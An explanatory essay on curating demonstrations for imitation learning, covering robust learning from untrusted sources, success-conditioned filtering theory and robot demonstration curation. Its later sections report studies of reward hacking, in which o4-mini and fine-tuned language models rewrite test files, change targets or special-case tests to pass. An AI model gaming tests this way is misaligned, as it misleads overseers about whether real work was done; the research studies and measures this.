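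Health care systems have long graded people on outcomes. Hofer, Hayward and colleagues (1999), in *The unreliability of individual physician "report cards"*, studied physicians' treatment of diabetes patients at three sites in the United States between 1990 and 1993. They calculated the reliability of each measure, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between physicians. The typical physician's profile had a reliability of no more than 0.40. A physician would have needed more than 100 diabetes patients to reach 0.80, and at one site more than 90% of primary care physicians had fewer than 60.

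The standard formula behind such figures is

reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of cases per person and r is the share of the variation in a single outcome that depends on the person. Needing 100 patients for 0.80 corresponds to an r of about 0.04. In the ten-person example r comes to about 0.05. With 10 attempts each, the programmers' pass rates have a reliability of about 0.35, and with 100 attempts about 0.84. But reliability only means that the ranking would come out much the same next time. In this case it would put the exploiter at the top again, since cheating is a stable habit and raises the score more dependably than skill does.

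People also change their behavior once they know somebody is scoring them. Hofer and colleagues found that physicians with bad scores for blood sugar control could improve them dramatically by dropping the one to three patients with the highest readings the year before. Even detailed adjustment for how sick the patients were didn't prevent this. California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN PROFILING* quotes their worry that dropping patients might become the easiest way for physicians to avoid being excluded themselves.

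A demonstrator can also raise their success rate by skipping hard tasks, without cheating on any test. Suppose an ordinary programmer gets ten repairs, would complete six, and quietly skips three that look hopeless. Their record is then six passes in seven attempts, or 86%, which is better than the expert's. But the recordings contain no attempts at the hardest repairs, so a model trained to imitate them will face such repairs without having seen a person struggle with one. To prevent this, the developer must assign the tasks and count an abandoned one as a failure.

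Later evidence on physicians shows that scoring has varied effects. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a systematic review of work from 2000 to 2020, reports that public report cards on heart surgery in New York made patients 7 to 8% less likely to choose a surgeon with higher mortality. Similar report cards in Pennsylvania had no measurable effect on referrals. Another New York study in the review found a harmful effect on the selection of patients or surgeons, of 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points compared with states without such reports. Patients and insurers could also respond to these published scores, whereas a developer's private ranking affects only the demonstrators, though their pay may depend on it.

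### What an unknown cheat can do

A developer may suspect that some demonstrators act in bad faith without knowing which ones. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) worked out how accurately anyone could still learn the honest people's behavior. In their setup, each source supplies a batch of k samples, which here means k attempts by one person. A share ε of the sources is malicious and may supply anything, including data made up after seeing everyone else's. The rest are honest, but each may differ from a common target distribution by a distance of up to η. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all behaviors, so a distance of 0.1 could mean that one behavior is 5 percentage points too common and another 5 points too rare.

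They proved that the best possible error is of order

η + ε/√k.

If one source in ten is malicious, each source supplies one attempt, and honest sources are all alike, then ε = 0.1, k = 1 and η = 0. The error is about 0.1, up to a constant factor. With 100 attempts from each source and the same share of malicious sources, it falls to about 0.01.

A single strange attempt proves nothing about the person who made it, so a malicious source that contributes only one can supply anything. If a tenth of the sources do this, they can shift the overall average by a tenth. Larger contributions are easier to check. If honest people do something half the time, the rate for an honest person with 100 attempts will usually be within 10 or 15 points of 50%. A source far outside that range stands out, and one inside it can be off by only about 1/√k, where k is the number of attempts per source. If such sources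 make up a share ε of the total, they move the average by about ε/√k. This is a reason to record who made each attempt. If the developer pools 1,000 anonymous recordings, no method can do better than the k = 1 case.

The result covers only differences that the log records. If the log shows only pass or fail, an honest pass looks the same as one obtained by editing the test, and the theorem's guarantee applies only to the estimate of the pass rate.

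It also limits the total difference in probability but not the density ratio. Suppose honest people take some harmful action once in a million attempts, and the malicious tenth take it once in 100. The data then look almost exactly as if everyone took it once in a thousand attempts, and no statistical method can reliably tell the two situations apart. The action is about 1,000 times as common in the data as among honest people. For rare catastrophic actions, somebody has to read the episodes in which they occur.

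### Honest people who work differently

The η in the formula doesn't shrink with k. Qiao and Valiant also proved that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with unlimited sources. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this floor is about 0.17 for one attempt per person and about 0.11 for 100. The extra attempts lower the floor by only about a third, because most of what remains comes from differences among honest people.

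Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, point out that the best model for one real user is often not the best for another. If a developer assumes a large η, unusual people are accepted as honest, but a cheat can be just as unusual without being noticed. Assuming a small η in effect counts unusual people as malicious. If one programmer in twenty always rewrites the faulty function from scratch, and the developer's idea of an honest programmer never does, the theorem allows a method to treat that person as an attacker. Somebody has to look at what the unusual person does to decide whether the difference is acceptable, because the mathematics can't settle that.

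Qiao and Valiant guaranteed their general method only when fewer than one source in 900 is malicious, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible behaviors. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a fast person filter that tolerates a much larger malicious share, up to 0.4 in their proof. For any set of behaviors, it compares how often each source shows them with the median across all sources. Sources close to the median get a score of zero, and the others get the square of their distance from it. The method then deletes whole sources at random, with higher-scoring sources more likely to be deleted, until the total score is small enough. Each source it deletes is malicious with a probability of at least 0.95, so it may occasionally delete an honest person.

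In their simulations, the method does nearly as well as if it had known the malicious sources from the start, but the constants in the proof are loose. With one malicious source in ten and 100 attempts per source, the guaranteed error is about 1.5 on a scale with a maximum of 2, which is almost no guarantee. The method gives a score of zero to any source within 0.68 of the median. The exploiter edits the test in 50% of attempts, 0.49 above the median of 1%, so with these constants the exploiter would score zero and the method would remove nobody. The exploiter would score above zero only after about 190 attempts per person, whereas someone comparing the ten rows of the table would notice the habit at once. Theorems of this kind also assume many sources, and ten programmers are too few.

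### An audit of the ten programmers

With only ten people, the developer can look for edited tests directly. Suppose an auditor opens five of each person's 100 episodes at random and reads the changes to the test file. The auditor has a 97% chance of finding at least one edit by the exploiter, and a 5% chance of finding one by an ordinary programmer who edited a single test. If one edit is enough for exclusion, there is about a one in three chance that the audit also excludes at least one of the eight ordinary programmers. The audit would miss a more cautious exploiter, who edits tests in only 5 of 100 episodes, 77% of the time.

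The table compares four ways of choosing among the ten people.

| Rule | People | Episodes | Edited tests | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 10 | 1,000 | 5.8% | 60.5% |
| Keep the two best pass rates | 2 | 200 | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| Exclude the exploiter after an audit | 9 | 900 | 0.9% | 62.8% |
| Exclude the exploiter, then keep the two best | 2 | 200 | 0.5% | 72.5% |

Ranking people by pass rate gains almost nothing in honest repairs, because the extra passes come largely from editing tests. Excluding one person after an audit gives a slightly higher share of honest repairs, keeps 90% of the data and lowers the share of edited tests from 5.8% to 0.9%. If the developer also wants better programmers, ranking works much better after the exploiter is excluded, though it still cuts the data to a fifth and the imitator learns only two people's habits.

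The remaining 0.9% consists of eight test edits, each by a different person. To remove them by excluding people, the developer would have to drop all eight ordinary programmers, along with their 480 honest repairs, and train only on the expert's 100 episodes. Even the expert's clean record is weak evidence of perfect honesty, because someone who edits tests in 1% of episodes still has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without doing so.

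## Discarding failed episodes as a form of optimization

An episode filter removes the failures that a person filter leaves in the data. An imitator trained on the remaining episodes learns to act as people acted, given that they went on to succeed. Russo calls the result the success-conditioned policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

π₊(a|s) = P(action a | situation s, the episode succeeds).

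By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action among successful episodes is π₀·Q/V, the formula from earlier. Here π₀ is the probability that people choose action a in situation s, Q(s,a) is the chance of success after that action, and V(s) is the average chance of success in that situation. In the earlier repair, people rewrite the calculation as often as they patch it. Rewriting succeeds 90% of the time and patching 10%, so the imitator rewrites 90% of the time.

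Developers use this method under several names. In rejection sampling before fine-tuning, a language model writes many answers and the developer trains it on only the highly rated ones. Russo calls this a core part of how developers now finish training language models, and cites Llama 2 and Llama 3. The training data are the model's own answers instead of human recordings, but the calculation is the same.

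Top-percent imitation ranks episodes by return (the total reward earned) and imitates the best X%. Carey's quantilizers worked this way. The name comes from *Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced the method for comparison with its own. A Decision Transformer trains on all the episodes, each labeled with its return, and the user then asks it for a high return. The paper calls top-percent imitation unrealistic because finding the best value of X requires running the trained models to see which does best.

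### The problem that the filter solves

A developer who deletes failed episodes never calculates which actions are best. Russo asked what optimization problem, if any, the deletion solves, and found an exact answer that uses three quantities.

The first is an action's advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much the action raises the chance of success above the average for that situation. Rewriting has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Dividing the formula for π₊ by π₀ gives

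π₊(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1 = A(s,a)/V(s).

The filter therefore changes each action's probability in proportion to its advantage. Rewriting becomes 0.4/0.5 = 80% likelier and patching 80% less likely.

The second quantity measures how far a new policy π has moved from the people's policy, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a|s)·(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1)², summed over the possible actions.

For the repair this is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64.

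The third is action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action matters:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s,a) / V(s))².

The standard deviation is taken over the actions people choose, weighted by how often they choose them. It is zero if everyone does the same thing or every choice works equally well. For the repair, the squared ratio is (0.4/0.5)², which is also 0.64.

Russo proved that π₊ is exactly the policy with the greatest average advantage in the situations people reach, among policies whose total χ² distance from people's behavior is no more than the total action-influence. Both totals weight each situation by how often successful episodes pass through it. Specialists call such a limit a trust region, because the estimates of advantage come from human behavior and become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. Developers normally choose the size of the region,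 but here the recordings determine it.

The proof starts by rewriting the average advantage as an average of products. Each product is an action's relative change in probability, π/π₀ − 1, times its relative advantage, A/V. The constraint limits the overall size of the first factor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average is largest when the two factors are proportional. The limit is just large enough for them to be equal, and the filter makes them equal.

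The same algebra gives an identity that holds in every situation:

(average advantage of π₊)/V(s) = χ²(π₊‖π₀) = I(s).

In the repair, the imitator's average advantage is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32, and 0.32/0.5 is again 0.64. Changing only the first choice raises the success rate from 50% to 82%. Russo shows that the full gain is always at least this large. The imitator also learns to restart the server after a crash, which brings its success rate to about 88%.

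### Why the filter is conservative

Russo's own example is much less favorable. A person chooses between two slot-machine arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and pulls each equally often. The overall success rate is 0.5. Among the successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so the imitator pulls them in those proportions. Its success rate is

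0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005.

Filtering gains 0.00005, while always pulling the better arm would gain 0.005, so the filter closes 1% of the gap. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative gain of 0.00005/0.5. With enough recordings, anyone could work out which arm is better, but the filter barely uses that information.

For this reason Russo calls the filter conservative. It changes behavior only as much as the change improves the success rate, and when it fails, the imitator behaves almost the same as the demonstrators. To detect this, Russo proposes comparing the model trained on successes with the model of the original behavior at the steps of successful episodes, and adding up the χ² differences. For a perfectly trained model, the total equals the first-order relative gain in success. The comparison needs no new attempts, but Russo leaves open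 how well it works in large-scale training.

Using χ² also strictly limits rare actions. Suppose people take an action once in a million times in some situation. A policy with a χ² distance of 1 from them can take it at most about 0.1% of the time, whereas a KL divergence of 1, the measure in the usual penalty for language models, allows about 9.5%. The filter stays far below even 0.1%, because in any one situation it can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V(s).

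The limit restricts removing behavior much less than adding it. A policy that drops an honest method used by 5% of people, and keeps everything else in proportion, has a χ² distance of only about 0.05. Some other trust-region methods measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which would be infinite for the same change. An imitator trained on successes can therefore add very little new behavior and still lose much of the variety in how people work.

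The guarantee that the success rate never falls requires the imitator to match π₊ exactly and the label to record the success the developer wants. Filtering on passing tests, for example, guarantees only that the test pass rate will not fall. Scores between 0 and 1 meet the second requirement if the developer keeps each episode with a probability equal to its score. The guarantee does not cover top-percent imitation, which uses a cutoff instead.

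### When the recordings come from many people

The theorem assumes that a single policy produced the recordings, but ten people follow ten different policies. Russo notes that the situation can include the whole history of the episode, and with that definition the theorem formally applies without change. However, Q(s,a) then also reflects what an action reveals about the person who took it.

Suppose that an expert who passes 85% of the time always starts by clearing the screen, that an ordinary programmer who passes 61% of the time never does, and that each supplies half of the recordings. Clearing the screen fixes nothing, but 58% of the successes begin with it, so an imitator trained only on the successes does it 58% of the time. If the imitator has access to the history, it then continues as the expert would, because only the expert ever cleared the screen. Its success rate rises from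 73% to about 75%, as the identity predicts, even if its later choices do not improve. An imitator that sees only the current screen picks up the same habit but then mixes the two people's methods at every later step, and the theorem does not cover that case.

An episode filter is therefore also a mild person filter. In the ten-person example, the expert's share rises from 10% of the original episodes to 12.8% of the kept ones. The exploiter's share rises to 13.6%, because edited tests count as passes, and each ordinary programmer's share falls to 9.2%.

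### Finite data and repeated rounds

The theorem assumes unlimited recordings. In practice, filtering also discards useful training data, because an imitator can learn from a failed attempt how to carry out the parts that went well. According to *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), top-percent imitation learns only from the fraction of N episodes it keeps, while a model told each episode's return learns from all N. *Decision Transformer* reports that its model beat every version of top-percent imitation in most of the Atari games tested, where data was scarce.

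Discarding episodes can do more harm than good when most of the data is already good. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports tests with a robot that had to reach, slide, lift, or pick up and place objects. About 90% of the recorded episodes were good for reaching, sliding and lifting. Imitating only the top 90% lowered the average score from 0.924 to 0.899 for reaching, from 0.681 to 0.659 for sliding and from 0.823 to 0.784 for lifting. For picking and placing, about half the episodes were good, and imitating only the top half gave a score of 0.723, compared with 0.818 for all the data. Keeping the top 70% or 90% gave 0.789. All six filtered versions did worse than using all the data, though each difference is smaller than the reported spread of the scores.

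A developer can also repeat the filter by letting the imitator make its own attempts, keeping the successes and training again. Russo's result implies that no round makes the policy worse, but he left the long-run behavior as an open question, since progress could stall. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already largely settled it in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, which analyzed the same update under another name and proved that exact repetition reaches the best possible policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved convergence to the best policy for a broad class of problems and added limits on the number of rounds needed. Their best policy is the best one that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes, because an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

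When an episode consists of one decision, k rounds of filtering and imitation make each action's probability proportional to π₀(a)·R(a)ᵏ, where R(a) is its success rate. With the two slot-machine arms, the odds in favor of the better one grow by 2% per round. The imitator chooses it twice as often as the other after 35 rounds and 99% of the time after 230. By then, filtering has closed 98% of the gap to always choosing the better arm, compared with 1% after one round.

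Repeating the process therefore removes the caution that makes a single round reassuring, and it ends at the same point as a quantilizer whose q shrinks toward zero. From the second round on, the recordings show the imitator's behavior instead of people's. With limited data, the process can also lose rare actions. An action that appears in one attempt in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000 attempts, and if an imitator trained on that batch never takes it, later rounds can't bring it back.

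### Filtering by the robot's success

If every recorded episode succeeded, every Q is 1, the action-influence is 0, and filtering on human success changes nothing. Robot researchers often work with such recordings and still find that some demonstrations hurt the imitator, so they base their filters on whether the robot succeeds after learning from the recordings.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, call their method Demo-SCORE. It has four steps:

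1. Train an imitator on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task at several points during training, and label each attempt a success or a failure.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from the robot's posture whether an attempt will succeed, and select the version that works best on attempts from a different point in training.
4. Score each human demonstration by the classifier's average prediction over its steps, and drop those below a threshold.

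In robomimic's simulated Square task, filtering the demonstrations raised the trained policy's success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%, averaged over six mixtures of data. Adding the robot's own successful attempts to the unfiltered demonstrations gave 88.2%. The filter dropped between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. The success rate with filtering was still 92.0% when the robot made 10 attempts at each point in training instead of 100.

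On a real two-armed robot, filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points in four tasks, with 30 trials per result. In a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, it rose from 0 to 20%.

The deleted demonstrations had all worked for the person who gave them. When the task was to pick up a strawberry from a cluttered platter, Demo-SCORE tended to drop demonstrations that approached the fruit from above and keep those that approached from the side. People can do either, but this robot was unreliable from above. The filter removes human behavior that the imitator can't copy well, so it might delete different demonstrations for a different robot or a better model. Chen and colleagues note that the filter may reduce the range of situations the robot can handle, and recommend it only for the final stage of training.

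Their simulated results provide less evidence about differences between people, because scripts produced all the demonstrations for one task. The demonstrations for the Square task came from a mix of scripts and one skilled person.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each demonstration's effect more directly. It relies on influence functions, which use a trained model's gradients to estimate, without retraining, how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. After the robot has made some attempts, the method estimates how much each demonstration encouraged the robot's actions in each attempt. It counts this for the demonstration if the attempt succeeded and against it if the attempt failed. The developer then drops the lowest-ranked demonstrations.

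In one CUPID experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and one third picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The imitator trained on the original mixture always slid the bin and always failed. When trained on demonstrations curated with CUPID, it succeeded in 84 to 88% of trials. The sliding demonstrations were good when people recorded them and became harmful only because the bin changed. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used here, because it needs successful robot attempts as well as failed ones.

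In another task, a robot pulled a book from a shelf. In the demonstrations, the background color happened to correlate with one way of pulling, and the robot had learned to rely on the color. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%, or from 11 to 21 successes in 25 trials each.

Agia and colleagues also tested CUPID on robomimic's recordings from operators of different skill. A rival method selected demonstrations with higher quality labels, but imitators trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. How much filtering helped depended on the task. In a two-armed transport task, a version of CUPID that also scores consistency beat a published result using fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations. In the Square task, removing almost any demonstration made the imitator worse, which fits the earlier finding that even the inexperienced pair's data helped there. Demo-SCORE had relatively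 little effect on these recordings. Agia and colleagues attribute this to failed and successful attempts passing through similar situations, which makes them hard for its classifier to distinguish.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, QoQ, whose target can stay closer to human behavior. QoQ sets aside a few successful demonstrations and ranks the others by how much they should improve the prediction of those held-out actions when used for training. It scores each step by its best match among the held-out steps, averages the scores over each episode, and keeps the top episodes. If no demonstrations have been set aside, the robot's own attempts can replace them, and resembling its failures then lowers an episode's score.

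For a banana-grasping task, Lee and colleagues mixed 60 successful demonstrations with 40 failed ones and used QoQ to choose 60 to keep. Steps from successful episodes rose from 58.7% of the data to 83.6%, and the robot succeeded in 86.7% of trials, against 56.7% for the best rival method. Sorting by the success labels would have separated the episodes perfectly, so this test mainly shows that QoQ's ranking can recover the labels. In a harder test, the robot again had to pick up a banana, but the 80 demonstrations, all successful, used a peach, a mango, a snack and a pack of gum. Training on the half that QoQ ranked highest gave a success rate of 93.3%, well above the rate from training on all 80.

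QoQ scores each step, so the researchers also tried keeping the best steps from anywhere in the data. On the banana task, the robot did worse with these steps than with whole episodes. Grasping steps tended to score higher, so the selection left out much of the reaching that comes before them.

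## Luck and cheating that outcome filters keep

A demonstrator's episode can succeed through skill, chance or cheating, and a filter that checks only the final result keeps all three kinds. An imitator trained on the kept episodes copies the risky choices that succeeded by luck, but it can't reproduce the luck. It also copies the cheating, which works as well for the imitator as it did for the person.

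### Successes that chance produced

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use the example of two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favorite numbers. Only one wins, although both choices had the same expected winnings. To separate skill from luck, Pan and Schölkopf treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the result of any episode is

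result = V(start) + Σ A(action) + Σ B(nature's move).

V(start) is the average result, and A is an action's advantage, as before. B is how much nature's move raised the expected result above its average after that action. The A terms add up to skill and the B terms to luck.

In the earlier repair with the unreliable test server, people succeed half the time. One person rewrites the calculation (skill, +0.4), the server crashes (luck, −0.4), the person restarts it (skill, +0.4) and nothing else goes wrong (luck, +0.1). The total is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, a success. Another person patches the calculation (skill, −0.4) and the patch happens to pass (luck, +0.9), which also comes to 1. Both episodes are logged as passes, so an outcome filter keeps both, and a tenth of the episodes it keeps begin with a patch.

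This luck does limited harm as long as the label measures what the developer wants, because exact imitation of successes can't lower the success rate. It does more harm when the label ignores how bad the failures are. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a choice among three actions that appear equally often in the data. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average.

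Suppose the developer keeps only the episodes that paid exactly 1. Two thirds of them come from the safe action and one third from one of the gambles. That gamble must therefore have paid 1 half the time, and because its average is −2.5, its other outcomes must average −6. The filter deletes all of those losses. An imitator trained on the remaining episodes gambles a third of the time and earns

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

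on average, while the safe action would have earned 1 every time. The chance of being paid exactly 1 did rise, from 50% to 83%, as the theory says it should. More data wouldn't help, since the filter would delete the losses from any number of recordings.

Paster and colleagues found the same problem in two games, using Decision Transformers, which choose actions to match a requested high return. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a tile worth 128. The model won 57% of its games, and increasing the training data from 5% of 5 million steps to all of them didn't raise that rate. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time, and half of the data came from a player who only stacked pieces there. On a scale from −1 for always losing to 1 for always winning, the model averaged 0.80, and a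 version built on a simpler network averaged 0.24.

They also proved when conditioning on a result is safe. Given everything that has happened so far, knowing the result must not help predict what the environment will do next. Winning a gamble fails this test, because knowing that the episode paid off reveals how the gamble turned out. To avoid this problem, their method, ESPER, trains a network to sort episodes into groups that help predict the player's actions but not the environment's responses. It then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own. An imitator trained on these labels averaged 0.99 in Connect Four and won 81% of its 2048 games. The method needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the groups it forms.

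A person filter based on a long track record is also less affected by luck than an episode filter, because good and bad luck cancel out over many attempts.

### Raising the threshold

Many tasks produce a score instead of a pass or a failure, so the developer has to decide what score counts as success. Russo examines this choice with 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, but their payments cluster near 0 and 1, more strongly for some arms than for others. The last arm nearly always pays close to 0.9. People pull all the arms equally often.

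The fairest filter keeps each attempt with a probability equal to its score, instead of keeping every attempt above a threshold. The table's figures follow from the payment distributions that Russo specifies.

| Rule | Attempts kept | Share from the best arm | Imitator's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Keep with probability equal to the score | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
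| Score above 0.5 | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Score above 0.8 | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Score above 0.9 | 21% | 2.7% | 0.511 |
| Score above 0.99 | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the best arm passes it 92% of the time and the others only about 30%. At 0.99, the best arm passes only 1.5% of the time, because it is consistently good but rarely perfect. The most volatile of the other arms pass about 14% of the time, so the filter favors them and the imitator does worse than it would with no filter. Similarly, a developer who keeps only the fastest repairs may select for people who skip the checks and sometimes get away with it.

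Russo's formula shows why the gain rises and then falls. An imitator trained on proxy successes changes each action's probability in proportion to the action's advantage on the proxy. Its real gain in a situation is therefore the covariance between the real advantage and the proxy advantage, divided by the average proxy score. Dividing that by the gain from filtering on the true result gives

(gain from the proxy)/(gain from the true result) = (sharpness of the proxy/sharpness of the true result) × alignment.

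Sharpness is the square root of action-influence, so it measures how much the choice of action affects the score. Alignment is the correlation between an action's real advantage and its proxy advantage, across the actions people take. Both advantages are calculated assuming that people's later behavior stays the same.

With a threshold of 0.8, the proxy is about 2.9 times as sharp as the true score and its alignment is 0.90, so it gains about 2.6 times as much as the fair filter. With a threshold of 0.99, the proxy is about 5.7 times as sharp, but its alignment is −0.18, so it loses about as much as the fair filter would have gained. A stricter filter can therefore do worse, and once the alignment is negative, more sharpness makes the loss larger.

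### An exploit always passes

Cheating makes the alignment negative by design. In the ten-person example, attempts that edit the test always pass and never repair the code, while the other 942 attempts produce an honest repair 64.2% of the time. Because every attempt that edits the test passes, the filter multiplies the share of such attempts by exactly one over the acceptance rate, from 5.8% to 8.75%.

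These figures assume that the demonstrators are identical and that only the choice at the critical step changes. If the developer could filter on real repairs, the imitator would never edit the test, and its rate of real repairs would rise from 60.5% to 64.2%. Filtering on passing tests instead raises the imitator's pass rate from 66.3% to 67.4% but lowers its rate of real repairs to 58.6%. Russo's formula gives the same answer. The proxy is about half as sharp as the true result and its alignment is −1, so the gain of 3.7 percentage points becomes a loss of 1.9.

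If the imitator can tell whose style a session resembles, the increase in test editing varies from person to person. An ordinary programmer edits a test in 1 of 100 attempts and passes 61 times, so deleting the failures raises the share of episodes with edited tests from 1% to 1.6%. The exploiter's share rises proportionally less, from 50% to 55.6%, because the exploiter had few failures to delete.

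Keeping only passing attempts raises the share of cheating most on hard tasks, where honest attempts usually fail. Suppose that 6% of attempts at the hardest repairs pass by editing the test, and only 10% of the others succeed. Out of every 100 attempts, the filter then keeps 6 edited tests and 9.4 honest repairs, so 39% of the kept data is cheating. A model trained to imitate that data would learn to cheat mainly when a task is hard.

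Each round of filtering and imitation multiplies the odds of editing the test by 1/0.642, or 1.56. If the editing rate starts at 5.8%, it passes 50% after 7 rounds and reaches 99% after 17.

### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a few cheats pass an outcome filter and further training follows. Their task is based on the number game Countdown. A model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both its answer file and the file containing the test, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A separate calculation, hidden from the model, shows whether it solved the original puzzle.

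The demonstrations came from OpenAI's model o4-mini rather than people. It produced about 16,000 attempts and sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were cheats. They fine-tuned other language models on the kept attempts, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, rewarding them for passing the test and for formatting their answers correctly.

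Khalifa and colleagues examined eight models, and only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to cheat and repeated the reinforcement learning. The table gives the results they describe for five of these models.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on the kept attempts, then reinforcement learning |
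|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No cheating | 80–90% at its peak, 96.3% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | No cheating | 80–90% at its peak, after a slower start |
| Llama3.2-3B | No cheating | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | No cheating | Below 20% |
| Llama3.1-8B | No cheating | Near zero throughout |

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Llama3.1-8B's earlier training may explain why it never took up cheating, but they didn't test this.

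The outcome filter contributed little to the rate of cheating. It failed to remove any cheats, but because it kept about 97.5% of all attempts, it can have raised their share only slightly, from just under 1.2% to 1.2%. Imitation didn't amplify the cheating either, since all of the models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate rose roughly eightyfold, to 96.3%, during reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing the same test that the filter had used.

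The few cheats were still necessary for that increase. When Khalifa and colleagues deleted them before fine-tuning and ran the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular way of cheating. Whenever the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated in the final test, it rewrote the test file, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

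In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on data fixed at 2,000 attempts, replacing honest attempts with cheats so that cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. In all three models, cheating appeared latest at the 5% level. Llama3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every level. At the 5% level, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%, and both reached between 45% and 52% at the higher levels.

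Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheats drives the effect, but at a fixed data size the number of cheats rises with the proportion, from 100 to 200 to 400. A comparison with the first experiment supports their conclusion better. Llama3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 attempts, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. The total amount of training data also differed, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proportion.

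Fine-tuning on mostly honest attempts may also have reduced cheating in one model. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but about 19% of the time when it was first fine-tuned on data that were 95% honest.

The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, an AI judge looked for solutions that copied the visible test answers. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

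Deleting the cheats was easy in this task because each one changed a file in a way that an automatic comparison can detect. A developer can check repairs for edited tests in the same way, but a program can't so easily detect a repair that leaves the tests alone and works only for the tested prices.

### When no kept episode cheats

Deleting every cheating episode may not remove the tendency to cheat if the remaining episodes still carry traces of it. Researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples. An AI judge did most of the screening,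 and one researcher read many of the answers and removed two or three cheats it had missed.

When they trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers but removed the instruction that had encouraged cheating, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they left the instruction in place, training on the same answers made it cheat less. The answers included the model's written reasoning. In half of these passages it mentioned the tests, in about a third it stated an intention to pass them, and in a fifth it noted that a test was wrong. The model had apparently learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, and this sometimes led it to cheat.

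The researchers reported that this training produced nearly as much cheating as training on only cheats, but critics pointed out that the comparison model had seen the encouraging instruction during training, which may have taught it to cheat only when told to. Others found the result unsurprising, because models trained on answers written under an instruction, but presented without it, are known to behave as though they had received that instruction. Critics also noted that nobody had tested whether the effect persists when the examples contain only the program code, and that the screening may have favored problems that were hard to cheat on, leaving examples in which the model talks about cheating without doing it.

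The effect also depended on how often the model already cheated. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, and they confirmed it only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

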